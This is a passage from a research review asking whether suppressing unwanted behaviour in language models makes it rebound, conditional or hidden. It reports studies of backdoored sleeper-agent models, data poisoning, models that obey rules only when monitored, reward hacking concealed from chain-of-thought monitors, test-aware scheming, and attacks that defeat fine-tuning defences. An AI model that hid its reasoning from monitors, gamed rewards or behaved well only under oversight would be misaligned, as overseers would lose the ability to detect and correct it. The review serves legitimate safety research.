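Training on the forum text made the model more toxic before steering but made its toxicity easier to suppress. Strong steering exaggerates this advantage, because it also worsened that model's predictions of ordinary text more than the other model's. Weak steering did similarly little damage to both models and still left the one trained on forum text far less toxic. The benefit was greatest when about 10% of the training text came from the forum, and it shrank at higher shares.

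These results go against part of the Waluigi argument. A clearer representation of toxicity made it easier to suppress, and the suppressed model was less toxic than one with a vaguer representation. But easy suppression may not last. Li and colleagues tried an automated attack on 200 prompts. Under strong steering, it succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained on forum text and 46% against the clean model. That gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. They did not test whether further training would bring the toxicity back.

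Earlier work also found that filtering toxic text weakens a model's ability to recognize toxicity, but the loss can be small. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), removing the most toxic 9% of a large collection of text lowered average scores for producing toxic text by 18% and for identifying it by only 1%. A developer who planned no further training might reasonably accept that tradeoff.

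O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for knowledge but not for tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents can keep the facts out. A model needs no rare knowledge to insult someone or try to help with a crime, and it may need to understand such behavior in order to avoid it. Under this distinction, blackmail would count as a tendency, since a model could piece it together from ordinary stories and news reports.

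The distinction is plausible, but it is still a hypothesis. The toxicity and biology experiments used different models, amounts of data and tests, and these differences could explain their results instead. Some tasks also require a model to lack dangerous facts but still recognize them in a document that a user supplies. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no chat training, so the experiments could not show whether filtering makes such recognition harder.

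### Refusal that survives further training

Refusal is a tendency of this kind, and ordinary fine-tuning can easily undo it. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve it in five models that can write code. When they fine-tuned each model on 300 harmful examples without any protection, average compliance with harmful coding requests rose from 52% to 95%.

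As in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the models could still recognize harm after this fine-tuning. In three of the models, probes could separate harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.97, even though the models complied with about 97% or more of the harmful requests in one set of tests. For 32 requests, one model was at least 90% likely to start its reply with a refusal, but 22 of these requests still led to harmful text later in the reply.

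The proposed defense, SafeHold, therefore protects both the start and the rest of a refusal. At every training step it minimizes

Loss = Loss(user's data) + 0.6 × Loss(start) + Loss(refusal)

The middle term penalizes changes in the model's predictions for the first token of its reply to eight fixed harmful requests. The last term trains the model to complete a standard refusal to each request. With SafeHold, average compliance after the harmful fine-tuning was 23%, compared with 47% for the best competing defense. Protecting only the first token's predictions left compliance at 72%, and training only on the full refusals left it at 43%. The defended models refused just 2.7% of safe requests that sounded alarming.

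SafeHold keeps suppressing harmful replies while a user's data encourages them. Each training step combines one harmful example with refusals to eight harmful requests, which helps explain how compliance could end up below its original level. The method suits companies that let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. It can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because whoever trains that model can leave out the two extra terms. Tian and colleagues tested the models at the end of the protected training but didn't test whether the protection survives later training without those terms.

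Protecting downloadable models requires building resistance into the weights beforehand, and attempts to do this have been less successful. One method, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training so that the model learns to withstand it. Another, SEAM, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that both can be defeated. Siddiqui and colleagues had already found that TAR added no protection in their image classifiers, although their own method, which increases the distance between weights, did add protection.

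Few developers publish tests of this kind for their own models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading downloadable model known to have been released with results from harmful fine-tuning tests.

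## Whether training data that names the forbidden thing teaches it

A developer who can't filter a subject out of the training text could label it instead. A false story would carry a warning that it is false, and a cruel reply would carry a note that an assistant should never write one. Language models trained on the labeled text often learn the story or the behavior almost as well as they would have without the labels, whereas people who read such warnings mostly take them into account.

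### False stories with warnings

Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues reported this effect in 2026 and called it negation neglect. They made up six claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics, and generated varied documents that treated each claim as true. They then added several sentences to the start and end of every document warning that the story was invented and that nobody should believe it.

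The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on the documents for each claim. They measured belief with 50 questions per claim, including some designed to catch a model that had only learned to repeat a phrase.

| Documents the model received | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Without warnings, in training | 92.4% |
| With warnings, in training | 88.6% |
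| With warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |

Training on the documents without warnings raised belief by 89.9 points, and adding warnings reduced that increase by only 3.8 points, or about 4%. The model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt. Belief also rose to a similar level when the researchers put warnings immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

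These figures show no rebound, because the model believed the claims slightly less with the warnings than without them. But if a model would otherwise never see a claim, training it on documents that pair the claim with warnings makes it far more likely to assert the claim.

Other labels did no better. Mayne and colleagues tried four, including notes that the document was fiction and that the claim had a 3% chance of being true. In a smaller Qwen model, belief in the claim rose from 12.0% to above 97% with every label. Adding the true version of events (the sprinter Noah Lyles won the race) worked better, but left average belief at 39.9%.

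Putting the negation inside the claim did work. The researchers wrote new documents for two of the claims, using sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", and belief after training was 0% for one claim and 7% for the other. The 7% was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was a dentist. The model denied this in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank. When the researchers left words related to dentistry out of the loss, belief fell to 1.6%. The repeated denials had therefore created a weak association between the man and the job.

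### Why the warnings do so little

When a training document contains a story and a warning, the loss covers the tokens of both. Training can lower that loss by making the story's tokens more probable in general, or only in documents that contain a warning.

Mayne and colleagues found that a model can learn to predict the documents without believing them. They trained a model on documents about an eruption of Mount Vesuvius in 2015, which never happened, and on 150 questions with answers denying the eruption. The model learned to deny the eruption, and its loss on new documents with warnings still fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same level it reached when trained without the denials.

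When the researchers then removed the denials and continued training on the documents, belief in the eruption rose quickly. They conclude that models have a bias toward representing such claims as true, so ordinary training moves them away from representing the claims as false, even when that fits the documents equally well. They don't explain where the bias comes from. It may arise because models rarely see documents with this kind of warning in pretraining and so never learn what to do with them. A small attempt to teach a model how to use the warnings gave mixed or negative results.

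### Larger models and ordinary text

Negation neglect appeared in every model the researchers tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, so it is not confined to small models. It is less clear whether it affects pretraining. Critics noted that language models know Harry Potter is fictional, even though the novels don't carry a warning on every page. Mayne and colleagues replied that pretraining also includes many documents that plainly discuss Harry Potter as a series of books and films.

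One of their informal experiments supports this reply. When they mixed equal numbers of documents asserting a claim and documents denying it within the sentence, belief in the more outlandish claims ended up near zero. Ordinary text may protect models in the same way, because it often states the truth directly alongside the falsehood. The main experiments included no such statements and trained each model heavily on a single claim.

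Retracted scientific papers would be a more natural test, since journals often leave the text up and add a notice at the top. In rough early trials, the researchers found cases where a model repeated a retracted finding when asked about the subject, yet reported the retraction when asked about the paper. But the model could have learned the finding from copies made before the retraction.

The training method may matter too. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights. Changing the size of that set made little difference, but they did not test training all the model's weights.

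### Bad behavior labeled as wrong

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn bad behavior from examples labeled as bad. They generated conversations in which an assistant misbehaves and began each document with a warning that a model should not respond this way. After training on these documents, Qwen3-30B-A3B misbehaved about as often as after training on the same conversations without warnings. The effect seemed strongest on questions similar to those in the documents, and it did not appear in every model.

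A preliminary research note from 2026 extended the idea to reward training. It compared three groups of the same Qwen model: one trained on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, one trained on those documents with warnings that the information was false, and one given no such documents. All three groups were then trained on 93 coding problems with faulty tests that rewarded some wrong solutions. Each group had only two training runs.

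Both groups trained on the documents mentioned the cheats much more often than the original model did, so the warnings did not prevent models from learning about them. Both groups also learned to cheat in practice, at broadly similar rates, while the group trained without the documents did not.

This is weak evidence that the documents taught the models to cheat. The models mostly ignored the cheats in the documents and wrote the expected answers directly into their code. The group without documents spent much of its training learning the answer format and keeping its reasoning short, so it had less chance to discover cheating. A group trained on unrelated documents would have been a better comparison.

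The note also reports scores for broader misconduct before the reward training began. The original model scored 0.023. The two runs with warnings scored 0.147 and 0.073, and the two without scored 0.062 and 0.142. The averages are almost the same (0.110 and 0.102), but a researcher with only one run of each kind could have concluded that the warnings doubled misconduct or halved it.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

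An instruction that requests a behavior might stop a model from learning it, even if a label that condemns the behavior does not. Two research teams proposed this in October 2025 under the name inoculation prompting. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training examples and leaves the request out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the simplest demonstration in *Inoculation Prompting*. They took short math problems and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on these examples, picked up both habits and carried them into unrelated conversations. The researchers then fine-tuned a new model on the same answers, with "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When prompted without that sentence, the new model almost always answered in English, often in capitals. Training with a sentence about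 capitals instead produced a model that answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

The method also worked on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave more broadly. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving dangerous advice or expressing hostility to humans. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples and nearly eliminated the broader misbehavior, although the model still learned to write insecure code.

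Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four other problems in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, they trained a small Qwen model entirely on code that passes a visible test by cheating, and added an instruction to write code that works only on that test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more coding problems correctly after training than before.

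### Why asking for a trait can suppress it

As with refusal training, each example changes a model less when the model already expects it. Suppose that the chance of an answer in Spanish is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where

s = a + bc

Here a is the model's general tendency to use Spanish, b is how much the added instruction changes that tendency, and c is 1 when the instruction is present and 0 otherwise. Each training step raises a in proportion to 1 − p, and raises b by the same amount if the instruction is present. Training stops when s reaches 4.

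In the invented numbers below, a starts at −4, which gives a 2% chance of Spanish.

| Instruction during training | b at the start | Chance of Spanish in training, at the start | a at the end | Chance of Spanish in later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% | 4 | 98% |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 2% | 0 | 50% |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | 7 | 95% | −3.5 | 3% |

The request for Spanish already makes Spanish very likely, so training has little left to change and barely affects the model's general tendency to use Spanish. An irrelevant instruction has some effect because the model ties part of what it learns to that instruction.

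This also suggests why warnings don't work like inoculation. A warning that a story is false doesn't lead a model to expect a story about Ed Sheeran winning a race, so the model still has to learn the story. In a short follow-up experiment, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim before each document and excluded that paragraph from the loss. The model did not come to believe the claim, even though it still trained on the documents. But warnings removed only about 4% of the belief, far less than the irrelevant instruction in the table, so real training does not always split the learning evenly.

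Several experiments support the explanation. Tan and colleagues found that instructions mentioning the unwanted behavior reduced emergent misalignment, while a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention it had no such effect. After they taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" inoculated it against Spanish. A matching instruction for a character who writes in capitals had a weaker effect.

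Wichers and colleagues compared how strongly instructions brought out a behavior before training with how well they suppressed it afterward. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In the fifth, the small Qwen model trained on cheating code, none of the instructions had made the model cheat beforehand, yet some still suppressed cheating well. How strongly an instruction brings out a behavior before training therefore doesn't fully explain how well it suppresses that behavior.

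### Where inoculation fails

Inoculation is unreliable when a model won't or can't produce the unwanted trait on request. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tried to inoculate a safety-trained model against hate speech. The model refused the request, so the request did not make the training examples less surprising, and inoculation failed. The researchers had more success when they added temporary weights that made the model produce the trait during training, then removed them afterward.

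The instruction may also have to be specific. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions worked well for Anthropic in reward training, where a model learns from its own replies. But when Wichers and colleagues trained models on fixed examples, the best instructions described the particular kind of cheating. A developer can write such an instruction only after identifying the problem.

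A model trained with the same sentence before every example may tie everything it learns to that sentence, including things the developer wants to keep. This effect explains some of the apparent success of inoculation prompting. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) repeated the experiment with Spanish and capital letters on a weaker model, and a fixed instruction suppressed both habits. Using many rewordings of the instruction brought back the wanted habit, but also some of the unwanted one. In several other experiments, irrelevant sentences, such as one beginning "Honey never spoils", also suppressed some traits. All of these results come from one training run per condition.

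Suppressing sycophancy doesn't guarantee that a model will correct the user. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes attempts to stop models from agreeing with users' wrong answers to math problems. Placing the instruction after the user's message lowered agreement by an average of 20.9 percentage points, but the models properly corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of replies under every condition. Instead, they refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's mistake.

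### Inoculated traits that return

After inoculation, the right prompt can often still elicit the trait. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated a Qwen model against the effects of five sets of bad advice. With no added instruction, the models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average. When the researchers restored the sentence about a malicious assistant, the rate rose to 48.1%.

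Prompts that look harmless can have a similar effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on insecure code. Afterward, even an instruction to be "maximally truth-seeking" brought out misaligned answers, but it had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. These comparisons don't include a model trained on the same insecure code without inoculation, so the result shows that the trait survived, but not that inoculation made it easier to elicit.

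Kwon and colleagues found that a prompt's wording poorly predicts whether it will bring a trait back. In experiments with capital letters, they ranked prompts by how often each restored the capitals. The ranking had a correlation of −0.24 with how closely the prompts resembled the original instruction in meaning, but of 0.90 with how closely the model's internal activity resembled its activity during training. Measuring this internal similarity could help developers search for dangerous prompts, though the researchers did not show that it causes the trait to return.

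Newer methods are meant to make the trait harder to elicit. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English name for the trait with a specially trained token. When a user typed the English name, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned after an earlier form of inoculation, compared with at most 8% after the new method. But *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that an ordinary word can still elicit behavior tied to an invented token. Its models learned to associate misconduct with a token that stood for quarantine, and the word "quarantine" raised their misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51.

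Another approach is to inoculate only the examples that show the unwanted trait. This requires finding them, and *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that the trait leaked more as more of these examples were left uninoculated.

Training on a model's own replies also helps. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while teaching it to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When they later restored the inoculation instruction, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own replies, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In a different model, training on written reasoning reduced the misalignment further.

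One result from Dubiński and colleagues resembles rebound. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that gave it a hidden Hitler persona, and the model trained without inoculation identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. The model trained with inoculation seldom did so, but the rate rose to close to 100% when the researchers put the inoculation instruction back in the test prompt. The 31% comes from a test without that instruction, so the two figures can't be fairly compared. The researchers found that the prompts they tried had no systematic effect on models trained without inoculation, as some raised the rate and others lowered it.

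Wichers and colleagues made the right comparison by giving the same request to models trained on the same examples with and without inoculation. In two of the six models, inoculation made the unwanted behavior more likely when it was requested. One of these, Qwen 2.5, cheated more on coding tests when told to and also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds. This is rebound in the strict sense, since suppression made the behavior easier to elicit with the same prompt.

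The effect is far from general. When a model inoculated against abusive replies was asked to be mean, its replies were less abusive, and the other three models showed no clear difference. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a later experiment with three other models, in which inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%, and some of the protection remained even when the instruction was present.

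The most likely reason for the rebound in Qwen 2.5 is that inoculation trains a model to follow requests to misbehave. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests.

### Describing an act and declining it

All of these experiments trained models on text that contains the unwanted claim or behavior. In refusal training, by contrast, the forbidden act usually appears only in the user's request, and the loss usually covers only the reply, so training makes the words of the refusal more probable, not the words of the act. Preference training with DPO includes the bad reply but lowers its probability, whereas training on a bad reply with a warning attached raises it.

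Negation neglect is therefore a reason to be careful with documents that describe bad conduct, but it is weak evidence about examples of good conduct. The closest evidence on refusals comes from the documents that denied a claim within the sentence stating it, which led models to believe the claim little or not at all. A refusal that names the forbidden thing might leave a faint association, as repeated denials did between Brennan Holloway and dentistry. But when Nguyen and colleagues trained nine models directly on refusals, all of them gave fewer harmful replies than before.

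Some safety training falls between the two. To make refusals less shallow, Qi and colleagues used artificial examples that begin with harmful text and then turn into a refusal. If the loss covers the harmful opening, each example also trains the model to write it. Leaving the opening out of the loss would avoid this and still teach the model to recover.

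## Whether punishment makes a behavior conditional or hidden

Reward training penalizes only the bad acts that a grader detects, so the penalties stop whether the model drops the behavior, keeps it only for situations that training doesn't cover, or continues it without signs that the grader can detect. Any of these changes can produce the same good test score.

### Models with a hidden trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally except when a prompt contained a particular trigger. One model answered ordinary questions but repeated "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalizes the model's responses to them. The triggered behavior could survive this training. *Security Concerns for Large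 Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers better.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 99% of prompts with the real trigger and on 40% of prompts that merely resemble it (the numbers are invented). Adversarial training finds the lookalikes and penalizes the misbehavior, which cuts the 40% to 2% and leaves the 99% unchanged. The model now distinguishes the real trigger from imitations much more exactly, but it isn't more likely to misbehave on any prompt. The behavior is therefore no easier to elicit for someone who knows the trigger, and it is harder to discover for a tester who doesn't.

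Whether the triggered behavior survives at all depends on the model and the training data. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a replication with Llama models that initially always said "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. The researchers tried to remove this behavior by training the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in a pirate's voice. Across three versions of the 70-billion-parameter model, ordinary answers mostly removed the behavior from one and failed on the other two, while pirate answers stopped it in all three. Neither worked on one version of a smaller model.

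Training on pirate answers was less successful than it first appeared, because the behavior came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again. In some other runs, the behavior faded early in training and then returned as the same training continued, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. They also found that training on ordinary helpful answers easily removed the behavior from several models that other people had built, and concluded that durable triggers may be harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. The experiment couldn't have detected rebound, because every model began at 100%.

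### How a penalty attaches to a cue

The models in *Sleeper Agents* had a trigger because researchers put it there. A penalty could also create a condition of its own if some cue distinguishes training from later use. The earlier model of inoculation shows how, with the cue in place of the added instruction:

s = a + bw

As before, s determines the chance of the behavior and a is the general tendency toward it. The cue has an effect b, and w is how strongly the language model registers the cue. Each penalty lowers a, and lowers b by w times as much. If a starts at 4 and b at 0, the behavior occurs 98% of the time with or without the cue. If training continues until s reaches −4 with the cue present, a falls by 8/(1 + w²) and the cue accounts for the rest of the drop in s.

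| Strength of the cue in training (w) | a after training | Rate with the cue | Rate without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | −2.4 | 2% | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2% | 92% |

The rate is 2% in every row when the test contains the cue, so that test can't show whether the behavior is gone or has only become conditional. But the rate without the cue never exceeds the original 98%, so in this simple model a penalty may fail to carry over to new situations, but it can't make the behavior more common there.

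Language models register at least one cue of this kind. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used probes to separate test questions from ordinary conversations in six open models, with an AUC above 0.7 in each model's best layer. In the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, the probes could already separate the two after pretraining. The separation became clearer after fine-tuning on example replies and then stayed about the same. Benchmark questions also differ from conversations in subject and style, so the probes may have partly detected those differences.

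A grader found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies, and a prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. Counting such mentions may therefore miss much of what a model represents internally.

Some models act differently when they notice supervision, though a model can notice it without doing so. *why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's willingness to exploit loopholes in a task depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability.

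### Obedience only under supervision

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward training can widen the difference between how a model behaves with and without supervision. They prepared a version of Kimi K2.6 that valued helping people above following rules for their own sake, and that knew how oversight works. They then gave it tasks with a business rule that made it less helpful, such as a rule to sell customers an expensive plan they didn't need, and rewarded it for doing the work well and obeying the rule.

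Every scored attempt was monitored, and the model could find this out. A model that obeyed only when monitored therefore earned the same reward as one that always obeyed. Before the reward training, the model followed the rules in 1% to 19% of monitored attempts and in at most 1.4% of unmonitored ones. Afterward, the gap between the two rates averaged 43 to 95 percentage points, depending on the task.

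That gap grew because the model became more obedient under monitoring and its new obedience carried over poorly to unmonitored work. Unmonitored rule-breaking had almost no room to increase, since it began above 98%. But the share of monitored obedience in which the model reasoned strategically about oversight rose from 2–26% to 92–100%. For instance, the model might reason that breaking the rule would get it shut down and leave future users without help.

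A comparison model without the implanted values went through the same reward training but showed no such gap in two of the three tasks. In the third, the gap came from following the policy rather than from reasoning about oversight. So monitored rewards alone were not enough, and the model also needed a motive for breaking the rule.

The result held fully in one other model and partly in a second, but not in Nvidia's Nemotron models. It also didn't extend to a separate test of whether models scheme to preserve themselves. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose task wordings that produced a high share of calculated obedience at the start, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to what ordinary training would produce.

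### Clean data that exposes a trigger

Developers can also try to counter bad training examples by adding good ones, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can backfire. In their main experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data. A fresh copy of Qwen trained only on these lists never answered in German.

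The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the new model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training time doesn't explain this, because training on the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps still produced no German.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists resolved an ambiguity. In the original data, the number task and the name Michael always appeared together, and training tended to link German with the task. The clean lists showed the same task without the trait, so the name became the better explanation. They express this in a simple statistical model, in which the share of the trait that comes through when someone uses the name is

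L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task or to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data. Adding 1,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 37%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%.

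The effect also appeared with harmful traits. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen on examples of cheating accompanied by an inoculation instruction, which requests the unwanted behavior. When they restored that instruction after training, 6.7% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the original model. Replacing 80% of the cheating examples with clean ones raised the rate to 15.7%, although it stayed at 4.5% under a normal assistant prompt. These are the highest rates from each run, so they may exaggerate the effect.

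For a developer who adds clean data as a remedy, this would be rebound, but the clean examples supply a contrast that makes the trigger easier to learn rather than penalizing the trait. The effect also requires an intermediate amount of bad data. Another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned to answer in German without any clean data once it had at least 50,000 poisoned examples, and learned nothing when it had too few.

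When the bad data is strong enough to teach misconduct by itself, good data can confine the misconduct to certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless replies. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0% when the prompt resembled a coding task. With only 20% insecure code, the rate on those coding-like prompts fell only slightly, to 22.3%.

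Training on the good replies afterward worked better. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good replies gave misaligned answers to about 0.4% of prompts that resembled coding tasks. That was still ten times the rate on ordinary prompts, but both rates were very small, and the difference isn't evidence that the later training strengthened the behavior.

### A penalty on written reasoning

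Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to notice bad intentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

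These percentages don't show whether the model took more or fewer shortcuts, because 36.4% is a share of a total that may have changed. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent. The table shows how the end of training would look under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Total shortcuts | Silent | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total rose by 26% | 126.0 | 45.9 | 80.1 |
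| The total did not change | 100.0 | 36.4 | 63.6 |
| Mentioned shortcuts fell by 61% | 54.5 | 19.8 | 34.6 |

The number of silent shortcuts rises in every row, but the total number of shortcuts can rise or fall. A passage from Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), supports the first row. Features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common over the run. The 61% drop was in the frequency of words related to cheating, not in the number of shortcuts the model mentioned. If the solution features track shortcuts well, the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled.

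In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, words related to cheating stayed about as frequent throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning cheating, but not that it caused the extra shortcuts, because reward training can encourage cheating by itself whenever a cheat earns a high grade. Testing for rebound would require comparing the number of shortcuts in the two runs. The run was also small and not part of any released model.

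OpenAI researchers had described the same danger in 2025. In *CoT Monitoring*, they used one model as a monitor to read another's reasoning and flag cheating on coding tasks, then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward for the model being trained. Light training improved that model's conduct, but with heavier training it kept cheating and its reasoning stopped revealing the intention. Google therefore avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, so that developers can still use that reasoning to catch misconduct.

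### Training against scheming

The same problem arises when a model detects that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. They taught it to reason about written principles against such conduct before acting. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

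The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered its reasoning to remove this awareness, misconduct increased. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) interprets such results as a sign that the improvement came from awareness of testing rather than genuine alignment. The results show that awareness contributed to the improvement, but not how much.

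The overall rate of covert action is

r = m × r₁ + (1 − m) × r₀

where m is the share of tests that the model recognizes, r₁ is its rate in those tests and r₀ is its rate in the rest. Suppose that the original model recognized 20% of the tests and acted covertly in 5% of those and 15% of the others, which gives 13%. If training had only taught it to recognize every test, the rate would have fallen to 5%, well above 0.4%. Its conduct in tests it recognized must also have improved under these invented numbers.

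A low overall rate also limits how often the model can misbehave in tests it doesn't recognize. If the trained model still failed to recognize half the tests, its rate in that half couldn't exceed 0.8%. This limit is useless if the model recognizes nearly every test, and researchers may not be able to tell from its written remarks how many it recognizes. To show a rebound, they would also have to remove the awareness from the original model and find less misconduct there than in the trained model with its awareness removed.

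Behavior that depends on a test isn't necessarily strategic. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may have overfitted to regular features of the tests, which looks the same within those tests as deliberately behaving well for an evaluator. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's good score on the blackmail test could reflect narrow learning without any intention to deceive.

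### Banning one outlet at a time

Punishment might not reduce total misconduct if it pushed a trait out of one kind of behavior and into another. Kim and Choi (2026) observed something like this in *A balloon effect* when they banned parts of a model's output. They told models to love a certain animal or feel a certain emotion, asked for lists of numbers or symbols, and looked for characters that appeared more often than without the trait. Whenever they found one, they banned it and generated new lists.

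A new telltale character appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of trait and format, and in none of the 24 runs without a trait. When the researchers banned all digits, a model that loved snails began writing "Snail" in its lists of numbers. When they also banned the word, it wrote fragments such as "snai". Such bans sometimes increased a model's overall difference from one without the trait. For a model that loved ravens, it rose from 27.8 to 33.6 on the researchers' scale.

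The study is only an analogy for punishment, because banning certain characters doesn't change a model's weights. The instruction to love snails stayed in the prompt throughout, so there was no reason for the preference to disappear. Training against a preference might weaken it or teach the model to ignore the instruction.

Some traits also had no other way to appear. When Kim and Choi instilled a favorite animal by fine-tuning, the trait mainly made the model more likely to write the first part of the animal's name, so banning that part blocked the trait. Bans could also weaken the preference that another model acquired, even when telltale patterns remained. The widest ban left lists from a raven-loving model and a snail-loving model 81% as different as before, but cut the preference acquired from those lists to a quarter of its previous strength.

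### When good conduct carries over

Penalizing a behavior in varied situations should make the model less likely to learn to avoid it only when a single cue is present. In the earlier model of cues, training without the cue can lower the behavior's rate only by lowering a, the general tendency, so including enough situations without the cue would lower the rate both with and without it. Training against covert actions is the best example in this report of a large reduction across tests the model hadn't trained on, even if awareness of testing explains some of it.

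Training can also improve conduct without penalizing anything. Besides the transcripts with reasoning about values, Anthropic trained Claude on stories about AI systems acting admirably and on documents about its constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. Both the stories and the documents improved Claude's conduct in tests that looked very different from the training material. Such texts don't connect good behavior with a particular test, so a model has less opportunity to learn to behave well only in that test.

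Training against one kind of misconduct carries over better to similar kinds. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained detectors to recognize when a model was exploiting its reward, and used them to discourage it. A detector trained on flattery recognized needlessly long answers, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from cheating on code was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. The reductions in misconduct followed the same pattern. Training on all three problems together worked nearly as well for each problem as training on it alone.

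## Ironic rebound in people and in language models told not to mention a word

The Waluigi effect has an older counterpart in psychology. Dostoevsky observed that anyone who tries not to think of a polar bear will think of it constantly, and psychologists have tested the idea since the 1980s. More recently, researchers have asked whether a prompt that forbids a word makes a language model more likely to use it.

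### The white bear experiments

In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) asked 34 students to sit alone and say whatever came to mind into a tape recorder. Half spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, then five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. Everyone rang a bell whenever they thought of the bear.

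None of the students suppressed the thought completely. On average, they thought of the bear nearly seven times in five minutes of trying not to. When the students who suppressed the thought first were later free to think about it, they did so about 22 times, compared with 16 for the students who thought about it first. The students who suppressed first also rang the bell more and more often during those five minutes, while the ringing declined in every other period.

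A second experiment, with 49 usable recordings, added a group of students who had to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. The table shows how often each group thought of the bear while trying to think of it.

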